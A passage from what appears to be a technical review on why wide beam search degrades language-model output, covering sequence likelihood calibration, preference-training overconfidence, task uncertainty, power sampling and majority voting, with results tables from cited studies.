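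Recalibrating a language model differs from rescaling a reward model, because applying a temperature to each token can change which complete output is most probable. Rescaling does not help reward models, but this is no evidence that token calibration cannot help decoding. Success with reward models would also be weak evidence about decoding, since even correct probabilities can rank a bad output first.

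Over-optimisation would not occur if a reward model's score always equalled the expected true reward, given everything the selection rule uses, because a high score would then mean an equally high expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues rely on a proxy with this property in their proofs. Real reward models are trained approximations, and no one has shown that any of them has this property under heavy optimisation.

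The measures that have reduced reward over-optimisation improve the scores or change their order. Larger reward models and more data reduced it in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which combining several reward models, or lowering the scores of uncertain responses, made it less severe. None of these experiments compared reward models that ranked responses equally well and differed only in calibration. Larger models and more data may not help with decoding, since He, Sun and colleagues found no strong relationship between a translation model's accuracy and how much quality it lost with wide beams.

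## Whether training likelihood to follow quality removes the fall

Developers can also address the beam search curse with sequence likelihood calibration, which trains a model to give better outputs higher likelihood. In summarisation, it removed most or all of the fall in quality at the beam widths researchers tried, but they didn't test widths above 100 or exact search.

### Training a model to rank its own outputs

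Summarisation data usually pairs each article with one human summary. Ordinary training makes that summary more likely but never compares two other summaries with each other, and beam search has to make exactly that comparison. Zhao and colleagues therefore add another stage of training:

1. The model generates several candidate summaries for each article in its own training data, in most experiments by beam search with a width of 15.
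2. A program scores how similar each candidate is to the human summary. It compares the model's internal representations of the two texts over spans of one, two, four and eight tokens, so the score doesn't depend on shared wording alone.
3. A rank loss compares two candidates and penalises the model unless the more similar one is clearly more likely.
4. A regularisation term keeps the model close to the original, for instance by penalising changes in its next-token probabilities on the human summary.

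The rank loss for one pair is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; \beta - \log P(y_+ \mid x) + \log P(y_- \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $y_+$ is the more similar candidate, $y_-$ is the other, and $\beta$ is the lead in log-likelihood that the training demands. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the better candidate has a log-likelihood of −14 and the worse one −12. The loss is 1 + 14 − 12 = 3, so training raises the first and lowers the second. At −12.5 and −13 the better candidate ranks first, but the loss is still 0.5 because its lead is too small. At −12 and −13.5 the loss is zero and this pair has no further effect. The better candidate must end up at least $e^{\beta}$ times as likely as the other, here about 2.7 times.

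That ratio has nothing to do with how often people write either text. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 translators write the same flat version and the other 60 each write a different, better one. If the better versions resemble one another more than they resemble the flat one, any better version is closer to the human text in 60 cases out of 100. While its lead is between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, increasing the lead lowers the loss in those 60 cases and raises it by the same amount in the other 40. The average loss is therefore lowest when the better version leads by exactly $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the flat version, although people write the flat version 40 times as often. (This ignores the regularisation term, which pulls the model back towards its original probabilities.)

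### Results on four summarisation datasets

Zhao and colleagues tested summarisation models with about 50 million, 200 million, 500 million and 2 billion parameters. The four datasets contain news articles (CNN/DailyMail), BBC articles with one-sentence summaries (XSUM), personal stories from Reddit (RedditTIFU) and chat conversations (SAMSum). The table gives ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, for the 500-million-parameter model. The search adjusted for length only with the original model.

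| Dataset and model | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, original | 45.1 | 44.8 | 44.6 | 44.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail, trained | 45.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| XSUM, original | 46.2 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| XSUM, trained | 46.7 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| RedditTIFU, original | 27.8 | 26.9 | 25.5 | 24.1 |
| RedditTIFU, trained | 30.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| SAMSum, original | 52.9 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
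| SAMSum, trained | 54.2 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

The trained model's quality rises up to a width of about 5 and then stays level, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with the number of candidates. Training had a large fall to remove only on RedditTIFU, where the original model lost 3.7 points between widths 1 and 20. The original model lost less than a point on the two news datasets and nothing on SAMSum.

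The trained model also produced better output at beam width 1 (greedy decoding), so the training changed which tokens the model gives the highest probability, not just the order of candidates that only a wide beam reaches.

Another of their experiments is closer to the reward model tests because it used best-of-$n$ sampling with likelihood as the score. They drew up to 20 samples per article, leaving out the least probable tokens at each step, and kept the most likely sample. On RedditTIFU, the original model's ROUGE-1 fell from 25.3 with one sample to 21.9 with 20. On SAMSum, it rose from 50.5 to 52.2 with two samples and then returned to 50.5, the same rise and fall that imperfect reward models produce. On XSUM, it kept rising. After training on sampled candidates, the model scored higher with 20 samples than with one on all four datasets, although its SAMSum score peaked at five.

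The benefit did not shrink noticeably in larger models. On RedditTIFU, going from 1 to 10 candidates lowered the score of the smallest original model by 2.3 points and that of the largest by 1.3. The trained versions with 50 to 500 million parameters gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points from the same increase. On CNN/DailyMail with 10 candidates, the smallest trained model scored 45.2, about the same as an original model forty times its size.

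Length normalisation also became almost unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues combined the ROUGE scores from all four datasets into one score. Without length normalisation, the original 500-million-parameter model's score fell by 5.15%. Compared with the original model using normalisation, the trained model scored 3.42% higher with it and 3.31% higher without it. The trained model apparently no longer assigned higher likelihood to summaries of the wrong length. It also repeated itself less. On RedditTIFU, 0.90% of the original model's summaries contained an immediately repeated phrase, compared with 0.03% of the trained model's when neither training nor search used length normalisation to pick the output.

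 Normalisation itself accounts for part of that gap, since the original model's rate was only 0.26% without it.

### An earlier method at beam widths up to 100

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, had already trained summarisation models in a similar way. Their method ranks candidates by ROUGE itself and demands a larger lead the further apart two candidates are in the ranking. They applied it to BART, a widely used pretrained network, and tested much wider beams on CNN/DailyMail:

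| Beam width | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ROUGE-1 | 44.29 | 43.83 | 43.53 | 43.06 | 42.79 |
| BRIO, ROUGE-1 | 47.78 | 47.98 | 48.07 | 48.18 | 48.23 |

BART lost 1.5 points and BRIO gained about half a point, even though BRIO still did not rank candidates very well. When Liu and colleagues compared the best and worst candidates for each article, BART gave the better one a higher probability 54.8% of the time, barely above chance, and BRIO did so 79.6% of the time. Among 16 candidates generated by each model, the average rank correlation between likelihood and ROUGE was 0.05 for BART and 0.18 for BRIO, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

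Liu and colleagues also measured inference calibration and found that the expected calibration error fell from 41.0 to 27.2 percentage points on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.7 to 14.2 on XSUM. Training for better ranking therefore improved this kind of calibration as a side effect, partly because more tokens were correct and partly because the model became less confident.

An error of 27 points is still very large. Summaries vary more than translations, so more acceptable tokens count as errors, but BRIO was clearly not well calibrated in this sense. Its quality still did not fall, so good inference calibration is not necessary for avoiding the curse, at least up to a beam width of 100. Ott and colleagues' English–French model was well calibrated, but its quality fell steeply.

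### Why the success fits every explanation

If likelihood ranks outputs by quality, a better search finds better outputs, whatever made the ranking wrong before. The results therefore don't show whether the training corrected inaccurate probabilities or, if the mode was the wrong target, turned likelihood into a quality score worth maximising. They do rule out the idea that quality must fall whenever a beam search compares products of token probabilities, because BRIO works that way too.

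The second description fits the details better. Of the 11,490 human summaries in the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 contain the words "click here", left over from a web link. BART wrote the phrase in 96 summaries and BRIO in none. A model that accurately matched the human summaries would write it about 3% of the time, even though it never belongs in a good summary. Ranking candidates by quality gives a model information about bad text that it does not get from matching the training data.

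But the rank loss only compares candidates that a search has already found, and puts no direct limit on the likelihood of anything else. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with their ranking loss alone, it could still score summaries but could no longer write them. They also needed the ordinary training loss to keep the model's other probabilities sensible. Zhao and colleagues' method depended less on such a term, and kept about 85% of its gain without regularisation.

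Training doesn't directly penalize an empty summary that never appears among the 15 candidates, so it could still be the mode. BRIO's results suggest that a learned ranking carries over to many outputs outside the training candidates. But in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation tests, a beam of 100 missed the mode for more than half of the sentences, so only exact search could show whether these trained models have good modes.

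### The similarity score as a proxy

Zhao and colleagues sensibly chose to measure similarity with internal representations, partly to avoid training on the metric they report, ROUGE. But the training and ROUGE both compare the output with the same human summary, so a good summary that selects different facts from the article would score badly on both. The choice of similarity score also matters. Using ROUGE instead gave almost the same improvement (3.26% against 3.20%), while a cruder comparison of individual token representations gave only 1.64%.

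Liu and colleagues checked their results with BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Training on ROUGE raised BERTScore from 27.4 to 32.1, and training on BERTScore raised ROUGE-1 from 44.3 to 47.5. Training on either score therefore improved the other too, but both compare the output with the same human text. *BRIDO* (2025) points out that a summary with a higher ROUGE score does not necessarily contain fewer invented facts, and ranks candidates by their similarity to one another instead.

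Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, report human ratings for a related method, which they applied to translation models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each of about 2,000 English sentences per target language, they collected 16 translations from GPT-4o-mini and scored them with a neural metric that needs no human translation. The training increases the correlation between log-likelihood and these scores, and includes ordinary training on the highest-scoring translation.

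Speakers of Chinese rated 200 English–Chinese translations from each system on a scale of 0 to 6, without knowing which system had produced each one. The average rose from 4.77 to 5.49, and the trained model won 106 comparisons, lost 32 and tied 62. For Russian, the average rose from 4.79 to 5.21. These ratings make it unlikely that the improvement is only an artefact of the metric.

Training also made beam search much more competitive with sampling. Before training, a beam of 5 did worse than using a quality metric to pick the best of 10 samples. After training, it did about as well as picking the best of 100. This suggests that the model had learned much of what the metric measures. Wu and colleagues showed that translation improved at a narrow beam width, but they did not try exact search or beams as wide as 200, so they did not test whether training removes the fall in quality at wide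 beams.

### Preference training in chat models

Chat models offer a second test, because their developers usually train them on human preferences after ordinary training. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( b \left[ \log\frac{P(y_+ \mid x)}{P_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y_- \mid x)}{P_0(y_- \mid x)} \right] \right)$$

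where $P_0$ is the model before this training, $b$ sets how closely the new model must stay to it, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This resembles the rank loss, but it compares changes in likelihood, not likelihoods. Suppose the preferred response goes from a log-likelihood of −40 to −38 and the rejected one from −30 to −34. The preferred response has gained 6 relative to the other, so the loss falls, but the rejected response is still about 55 times as likely. Preference training can therefore improve a model without making its likelihoods rank responses correctly.

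Preference training also tends to make models overconfident. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes this to the optimum of the training objective. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model finds them equally likely. The preference odds are 1.5, and the optimal model gives A odds of $1.5^{1/b}$, where $b$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $b = 1$, A gets a probability of 60%, which matches the share of people who prefer it. Developers typically set $b$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the odds are about 58, so A gets 98%.

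Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured the effect on multiple-choice questions. Each answer is a single letter after a fixed question, so they were measuring token calibration at one position. Four preference-trained models had calibration errors of 14 to 20 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. Further brief training on questions with correct answers reduced the errors to between 2 and 7 points.

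The chat responses, however, stayed about the same, which suggests that token calibration doesn't determine the quality of ordinary responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, one model's win rate against GPT-4o went from 21.4% to 22.6%, another's from 26.0% to 26.8% and a third's from 24.2% to 22.9%, while the fourth's stayed at 2.6%.

Xiao and colleagues also report how often each model gave the preferred of two responses the higher likelihood, which is what sequence likelihood calibration aims for. The rate was 71% to 75% for the three models trained with DPO, and it rose by less than two percentage points when they corrected the answer probabilities. In one model, the calibration error fell from 19.5 to 2.4 points while this rate rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%, so a large improvement in one sense of calibration came with almost no improvement in the other.

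Calibration can also fail for whole answers that a model writes itself. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. This measure is related to inference calibration, but it counts meanings instead of tokens, so it does not penalise harmless differences in wording.

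In more than 650 evaluations, models without post-training were usually well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained ones were overconfident. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the original and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than the version that then went through DPO.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it can predict the training text better by lowering its confidence. Ordinary training should lower it, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to write, but preference training does not reward the correction. Reasoning step by step can also spoil calibration, because the model can't predict its answer in advance. On school mathematics problems, models without post-training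 became underconfident when they reasoned this way, since their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

Further preference training does not always make calibration worse. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model three kinds of further training on the same data and tested it on seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open-ended answers, the probability of "yes" when they asked the model to judge its own answer. The last column shows how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one.

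| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error, points | Right answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 | 80.6% |
| Example answers | 82.0% | 3.4 | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 13.5 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 78.5% |

Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning and DPO for overconfidence, but in this experiment both slightly reduced the calibration error. Most of that reduction probably came from higher accuracy. With DPO, accuracy rose even though confidence became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a first round.

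None of these chat-model experiments used a wide beam, so they are better evidence about ordinary output than about the curse. Overconfidence might protect a chat model from one form of the curse, in which an empty output is the most probable. If the tokens of a 100-token response have a geometric mean probability of 0.7, the response has a likelihood of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, and even a very improbable empty output can be more probable. If preference training raises the mean to 0.95, justifiably or not, the likelihood becomes about 0.006, and an empty output would need a probability above about 0.6% to outrank the response.

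## Whether the range of acceptable answers decides the outcome

In some tasks, such as correcting the grammar of a sentence, wide searches do no harm even when nobody has trained the model to rank its outputs by quality. Some researchers attribute the difference between tasks to the number of acceptable outputs. They argue that searching for the most probable output works when few outputs are acceptable and fails when the probability is split among many acceptable ones.

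Suppose a question has only one acceptable answer, and a model gives it a probability of 0.5 when the accurate figure is 0.9. The model is badly underconfident, but the right answer still ranks first unless a single wrong answer has all of the remaining 0.5. When a request has a great many equally good answers, as with the paper that has $2^{100}$ good abstracts, a rare bad answer can outrank each of them even if every probability is accurate. If the range of acceptable answers decides the outcome, the damage from a wide search should depend on the task, even when the models compared have equally accurate probabilities. If miscalibration is the main cause, the damage should instead depend on the calibration error, whatever the task.

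### Grammar correction and translation

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, state the hypothesis most directly. They measure the range of acceptable outputs by how much people differ when they do the same task:

$$u = \frac{\text{average edit distance between two people's versions}}{\text{average length of a version}}$$

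If two people's ten-word versions of a sentence are three edits apart, $u$ is 0.3. It was clearly higher for English–German translation than for grammar correction at every sentence length.

They then trained Transformers of the same size and design for both tasks, without label smoothing. The translation models covered four directions.

| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Quality as the beam widens | Peaks at width 4, then drops sharply | Levels off after width 10 |
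| Sentences where beam search misses the mode | More than 20%, even at width 500 | None above width 10 |
| Sentences where exact search needs at most 1,000 steps | About 50% | Nearly all |

The grammar model gave its most probable output an average probability of 40%. A 20-token output with that probability has a geometric mean of about 95.5% per token, and an empty output would need a probability above 40% to outrank it. For about three-quarters of the sentences in one grammar test set, ten beam search outputs together held more than half of the total probability. In translation, few sentences reached that share at any beam width.

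This comparison covers only two tasks, translation and grammar correction, and they differ in more than their range of acceptable answers. A corrected sentence is mostly a copy of the original, so its length is nearly fixed. Copying the source, which ruins a translation, is only a small mistake in grammar correction and sometimes the right answer.

Comparisons between sentences within each task avoid this problem. Sentences with a higher $u$ had somewhat more search errors under greedy decoding (correlations of 0.18 to 0.24), and their 100 most probable outputs held less of the total probability (correlations of −0.23 to −0.53). So probability tends to be spread more thinly when the range of acceptable outputs is wider. But Stahlberg and colleagues did not check whether the same sentences also lost more quality at wide beams, as the hypothesis predicts.

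### Translating from part of a sentence

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied the range of acceptable outputs while keeping the rest of the task the same. They took German–English and Chinese–English translations of TED talks and cut every source sentence to a fixed share of its length, from 100% down to 0% in steps of ten percentage points, but left the English translations whole. A model given only the first tenth of a sentence has to predict the rest, so many continuations are acceptable. They trained a separate model for each share, with the same design and settings, and did not correct for length when searching.

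Repetition increased smoothly as the source got shorter, from almost none with full sentences. In one example, the speaker says that a child born in New Delhi today can expect to live as long as the world's richest man did 100 years ago. Beam search with a width of 4 translated this almost perfectly from the full source, but returned "a child" eight times in a row when given a tenth of it.

As the source got shorter, the bias toward short outputs also got worse, and beam width had a stronger effect. Greedy decoding instead produced text that was far too long. Riley and Chiang had not expected the short outputs, because researchers mostly report them in translation and rarely in open-ended writing. They suggest that the bias goes unnoticed in open-ended tasks because people usually sample there instead of searching. Their random samples, 1,000 per sentence, were about the right length and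 no more repetitive than human text.

Accurate probabilities could produce some of this shortening. A perfect model given no source would assign the highest probability to the complete sentence that speakers use most often, which is probably short, such as "Thank you."

Riley and Chiang also tested whether thinly spread probability is enough to cause these failures. Label smoothing spreads probability too, but it had almost no effect on repetition or on the length of beam search outputs. The number of acceptable outputs must therefore matter for some other reason, at least in these models. The evidence conflicts, however, because Peters and Martins, and Liang and colleagues, had found that label smoothing strengthens the bias towards short outputs.

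Riley and Chiang think the simplest explanation is that the models' predictions depend too little on context. They compare these models with one that predicts each word only from how common it is. Such a model's most probable output is empty, greedy decoding repeats "the" forever, and random samples make no sense. Models given little or no source text showed milder forms of all three faults.

The word-frequency model matters for the calibration view because it has perfect token calibration, yet its most probable output is empty. Suppose sentences average 20 words plus an end-of-sequence token. The model gives the end token a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048, at every position, and the end token is correct at exactly that fraction of positions. The empty output has a likelihood of 0.048, and every other output has less, since its likelihood is 0.048 multiplied by the probabilities of its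 words. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still have an empty mode if its input does little to narrow down the next token. Translation from a full sentence and grammar correction are safer partly because their inputs narrow down each next token.

### Five tasks and a disputed case of Goodhart's law

*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) explains differences between tasks another way. It lists three reasons why likelihood may not match quality, which it calls utility. First, training is imperfect because data is finite and the training objective differs from the real goal. Second, the test data may come from a different source than the training data (distribution shift). Third, people may want something the model was not trained to produce, such as polite text from a model trained on the whole web (utility drift).

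| Task | Expected sources of mismatch | Likelihood and quality of the chosen outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from text | Training | Most outputs perfect |
| Translation | Training, shift | Correlation of −0.56 (beam search), −0.52 (greedy) |
| Writing non-toxic text | All three | Correlations between −0.10 and 0.10 |
| Designing non-soluble proteins | All three | High likelihood no guarantee of quality |
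| Judging sports statements | All three | Correlations between 0.07 and 0.11 |

The success of information extraction fits their account, since its training and test data come from the same source. It fits the range hypothesis equally well, since the output is a list of facts in a fixed format and there are few acceptable ways to write it. A task with a wide range of acceptable outputs and only training imperfections could distinguish between the two explanations, but the set doesn't include one.

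On the sports task, a model with 530 billion parameters answered 38.9% of the questions correctly without examples, 57.3% with examples, and 83% when the examples included reasoning. Its average log-likelihood rose from −2.47 to −0.17 and then to −0.07. Much of this rise may have occurred because examples fix the format of the answer and so narrow the range of wordings. The correlation between likelihood and quality barely changed. It was 0.09 without examples, 0.07 with examples and 0.11 with reasoning, although Josifoski and colleagues conclude that good prompts align likelihood with quality.

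They describe the negative correlation in translation as an instance of Goodhart's law, with likelihood becoming a poor guide to quality under heavy optimisation. The label doesn't fit well. Each point in the correlation is the output chosen for a different source sentence, whereas a search compares outputs for the same sentence. The two relationships can have opposite signs:

| Source sentence | Candidate | Likelihood | Quality |
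|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.50 | 60 |
| First | B | 0.30 | 50 |
| Second | C | 0.10 | 80 |
| Second | D | 0.05 | 70 |

In this invented case, a search for the most probable output picks the better candidate for each sentence, A and C. But probability and quality are negatively correlated across the two sentences, because the more probable of A and C has the lower quality.

If over-optimisation caused the negative correlation, the correlation should also be much weaker when the search is weaker. But greedy decoding, which searches the least of any likelihood-based method, had a correlation of −0.52, close to beam search's −0.56.

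The way they plot likelihood suggests a more ordinary cause. In the translation plots, they subtract the log-likelihood of the human translation from that of the output. An output identical to the human translation scores zero and gets a perfect BLEU score. Any output that scores far above zero must differ from the human translation, so its BLEU score will tend to be lower. If they calculated the correlations on the same scale, some negative correlation was almost inevitable.

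Josifoski and colleagues also compared the top five beam search candidates for each sentence, which is closer to what a search does. More probable candidates tended to be better in translation and information extraction where the final output was good, but in protein design they tended to be worse throughout. Protein design is therefore a better example than translation, the one they chose, of a search finding worse outputs because it favors more probable ones.

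### Sharpened distributions in mathematics and coding

Some of the best recent evidence that favouring more probable outputs does not always lower quality comes from reasoning problems. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved the accuracy of existing models without further training, just by favouring more probable solutions. They raise the probability of every complete output to the fourth power and rescale. Optimising a likelihood reward with a KL penalty gives the same kind of distribution.

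Sharpening the distribution over complete outputs differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose the opening "A" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single solution, while "B" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the openings have weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so "B" is chosen 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions instead gives "A" a weight of 0.16 and "B" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so "A" is chosen 57% of the time. Sharpening complete outputs favours openings that lead to one very probable text over openings that lead to many moderately probable ones.

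Nobody can add up the powers of all possible outputs, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated rewriting. The program writes 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. It then picks a random position in the text $x$, rewrites everything after it to get a new version $x'$, and keeps the new version with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{4} \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

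where the last fraction corrects for how easily the program writes each version. After ten such attempts it adds another 192 tokens. On mathematics problems, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 competition mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 198 difficult science questions. The last column is for models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers.

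| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened outputs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
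| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 63% to 77% of the gain in mathematics, and sharpening complete outputs adds another 3 to 8 points. The solutions did not get shorter; Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 679 tokens per problem, compared with 600 with ordinary sampling.

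The method also did better than ordinary sampling on 805 general requests, many of which have no single right answer. GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses with its own, and Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 7.1% with ordinary sampling to 8.6% with the method. Low temperature alone lowered it to 5.3%. A moderate preference for likelihood can help even when many responses are acceptable, but this result shows that not every way of favoring likelihood does.

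These results do not show that the mode itself is good. An exponent of 4 worked best, and Karan and Du say that maximising likelihood directly is not necessarily best for reasoning. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a faster approximation that matched or beat theirs in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports that neither method gets close to the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of compute. Both in effect search for probable text, and changing the exponent makes little difference. By the end of one Power-SMC run, the 64 parallel texts had only six distinct beginnings.

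They trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly, to see what it would produce. They also tried simpler ways of selecting for likelihood. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B with and without instruction training.

| Method | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, instruction-trained | Science, original | Science, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 39.0 | 73.1 | 28.6 | 35.9 |
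| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 31.9 | 35.8 |
| Best of several, by total likelihood | 62.6 | 75.9 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| Best of several, by average per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| Keeping the likeliest partial texts every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Trained to match the sharpened distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | collapsed | 41.0 |

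The original model collapsed into very short outputs when it was trained to match the target. The approximate methods avoid this collapse because they don't reach the target, much as narrow beams avoid empty translations because they don't find them. The instruction-trained model did not collapse and got the best scores in its columns. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction training better teaches a model how long an answer should be. In mathematics, choosing by total likelihood gave the original model no gain over low temperature, but choosing by average likelihood per token gained 4 points.

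These results help explain why the perplexity-guided beam search in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* did not help. Its three models were all instruction-trained, and its baseline already used a temperature of 0.7. Once the temperature was low, selecting by likelihood raised the mathematics score of Talwar and colleagues' instruction-trained Qwen model by at most 1.6 points. Of their methods, keeping the most likely partial texts is the closest to beam search over reasoning steps, and it lowered science scores for all three models they tested, including Phi-3.5-mini. These losses of 2 to 3 points are weak evidence because the science test has only 198 questions, but they are consistent with the beam search results.

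*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states the assumption behind this work that more probable continuations of the same prompt tend to be correct more often. The gains from moderate sharpening support this assumption for ordinary candidates, but the collapse of the original Qwen model shows that it may not hold for the most probable ones.

### Adding up the probability of equivalent answers

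A mathematics problem usually has one right answer but a vast number of acceptable solutions, so whether its range of acceptable outputs is narrow depends on what counts as a different output. One way to take account of this is to add up the probabilities of all outputs that give the same answer:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y) = a} P(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30, "Canberra" 0.20, "It's Canberra" 0.18 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.17, with the rest spread over other texts. "Sydney" is the most probable single output, but Canberra is the most probable answer, because its three wordings total 0.55. Adding up wordings doesn't raise the probability of an empty output, which has only one form, so that failure stays rare if it was rare before.

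A model is calibrated over meanings when these totals match how often its answers are correct. The models without post-training that Nakkiran and colleagues found well calibrated in this sense stayed so whether they replied with a single word or a full sentence, so a wider choice of wording did not make their calibration much worse. Size also made little difference, since even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

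They also tested their explanation that this calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answer before it starts to write. They trained small additions to Qwen models of five sizes to predict each model's answers from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where these predictions were accurate.

The 2026 findings on instruction training depend on the measure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared models from three families before and after instruction training. Their confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy, but the variety of wording in their explanations did not consistently rise or fall, and it was not consistently linked to calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to state their confidence and found that the instruction-trained ones were significantly worse calibrated.

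*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) instead measured confidence by the likelihood of the exact text. Calibration was worse after instruction training in five of eight pairs of models and better in three, with the error roughly halving in two of those three. Exact-text confidence may improve simply because instruction training makes a model use one format consistently and no longer divide its probability among several ways of writing the same label, though the experiment did not test this.

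Majority voting, which samples several solutions and returns the most common answer, is a practical way to estimate the totals. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compares an ordinary vote among eight solutions with one that weights each solution to imitate the sharpened distribution. With an exponent of 4, the weight is the cube of a solution's likelihood, so a solution that leads another by 5 in log-likelihood gets about 3 million times as much weight. The weighted vote therefore comes close to picking the single most probable solution.

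| Test and model | One solution | Ordinary vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics, Nemotron 4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Qwen3.5 9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Ministral 8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| Physics, Nemotron 4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| Physics, Qwen3.5 9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| Physics, Ministral 8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 |

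The ordinary vote did best every time. The weighted vote beat a single random solution for Qwen and Ministral, which is consistent with the gains from sharpening, but did worse than a random solution for Nemotron. On a third test, in programming, the weighted method helped two models and hurt one. This test used similarity to find the most typical solution, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

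Much of the difference depends on whether probabilities are added before or after sharpening. Suppose three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each lead to the right answer and one with 0.3 leads to a wrong answer. Adding first gives the right answer 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power before adding gives them 0.0048 and 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins. In one of the settings Yang and colleagues examined, sharpening raised the total probability of correct solutions from 0.433 to 0.464. But it also concentrated the probability of incorrect solutions on a single wrong answer, and the right answer's average lead over the most probable wrong one fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

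When many solutions share an answer, adding up their probabilities therefore restores much of the link between probability and correctness. It cannot help when the model gives most of its probability to a wrong answer, as Nemotron's score of 34.1% on the mathematics test suggests it often did. It also requires a rule for deciding which outputs are equivalent. This is easy for numbers but harder for translations, because two good translations may differ in tone or emphasis.

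## Whether other selection rules work with the same probabilities

Adding up the probabilities of equivalent answers changes how a program chooses an output without changing the model. Several other selection rules do the same, and each can serve as a test. If a rule produces good output from the same probabilities that gave bad output under a wide search, the probabilities contained enough information and the problem was maximising likelihood. The test is less clear when the rule also uses outside knowledge, such as a metric trained on human ratings, because that knowledge may account for some of the improvement.

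### Correcting for length

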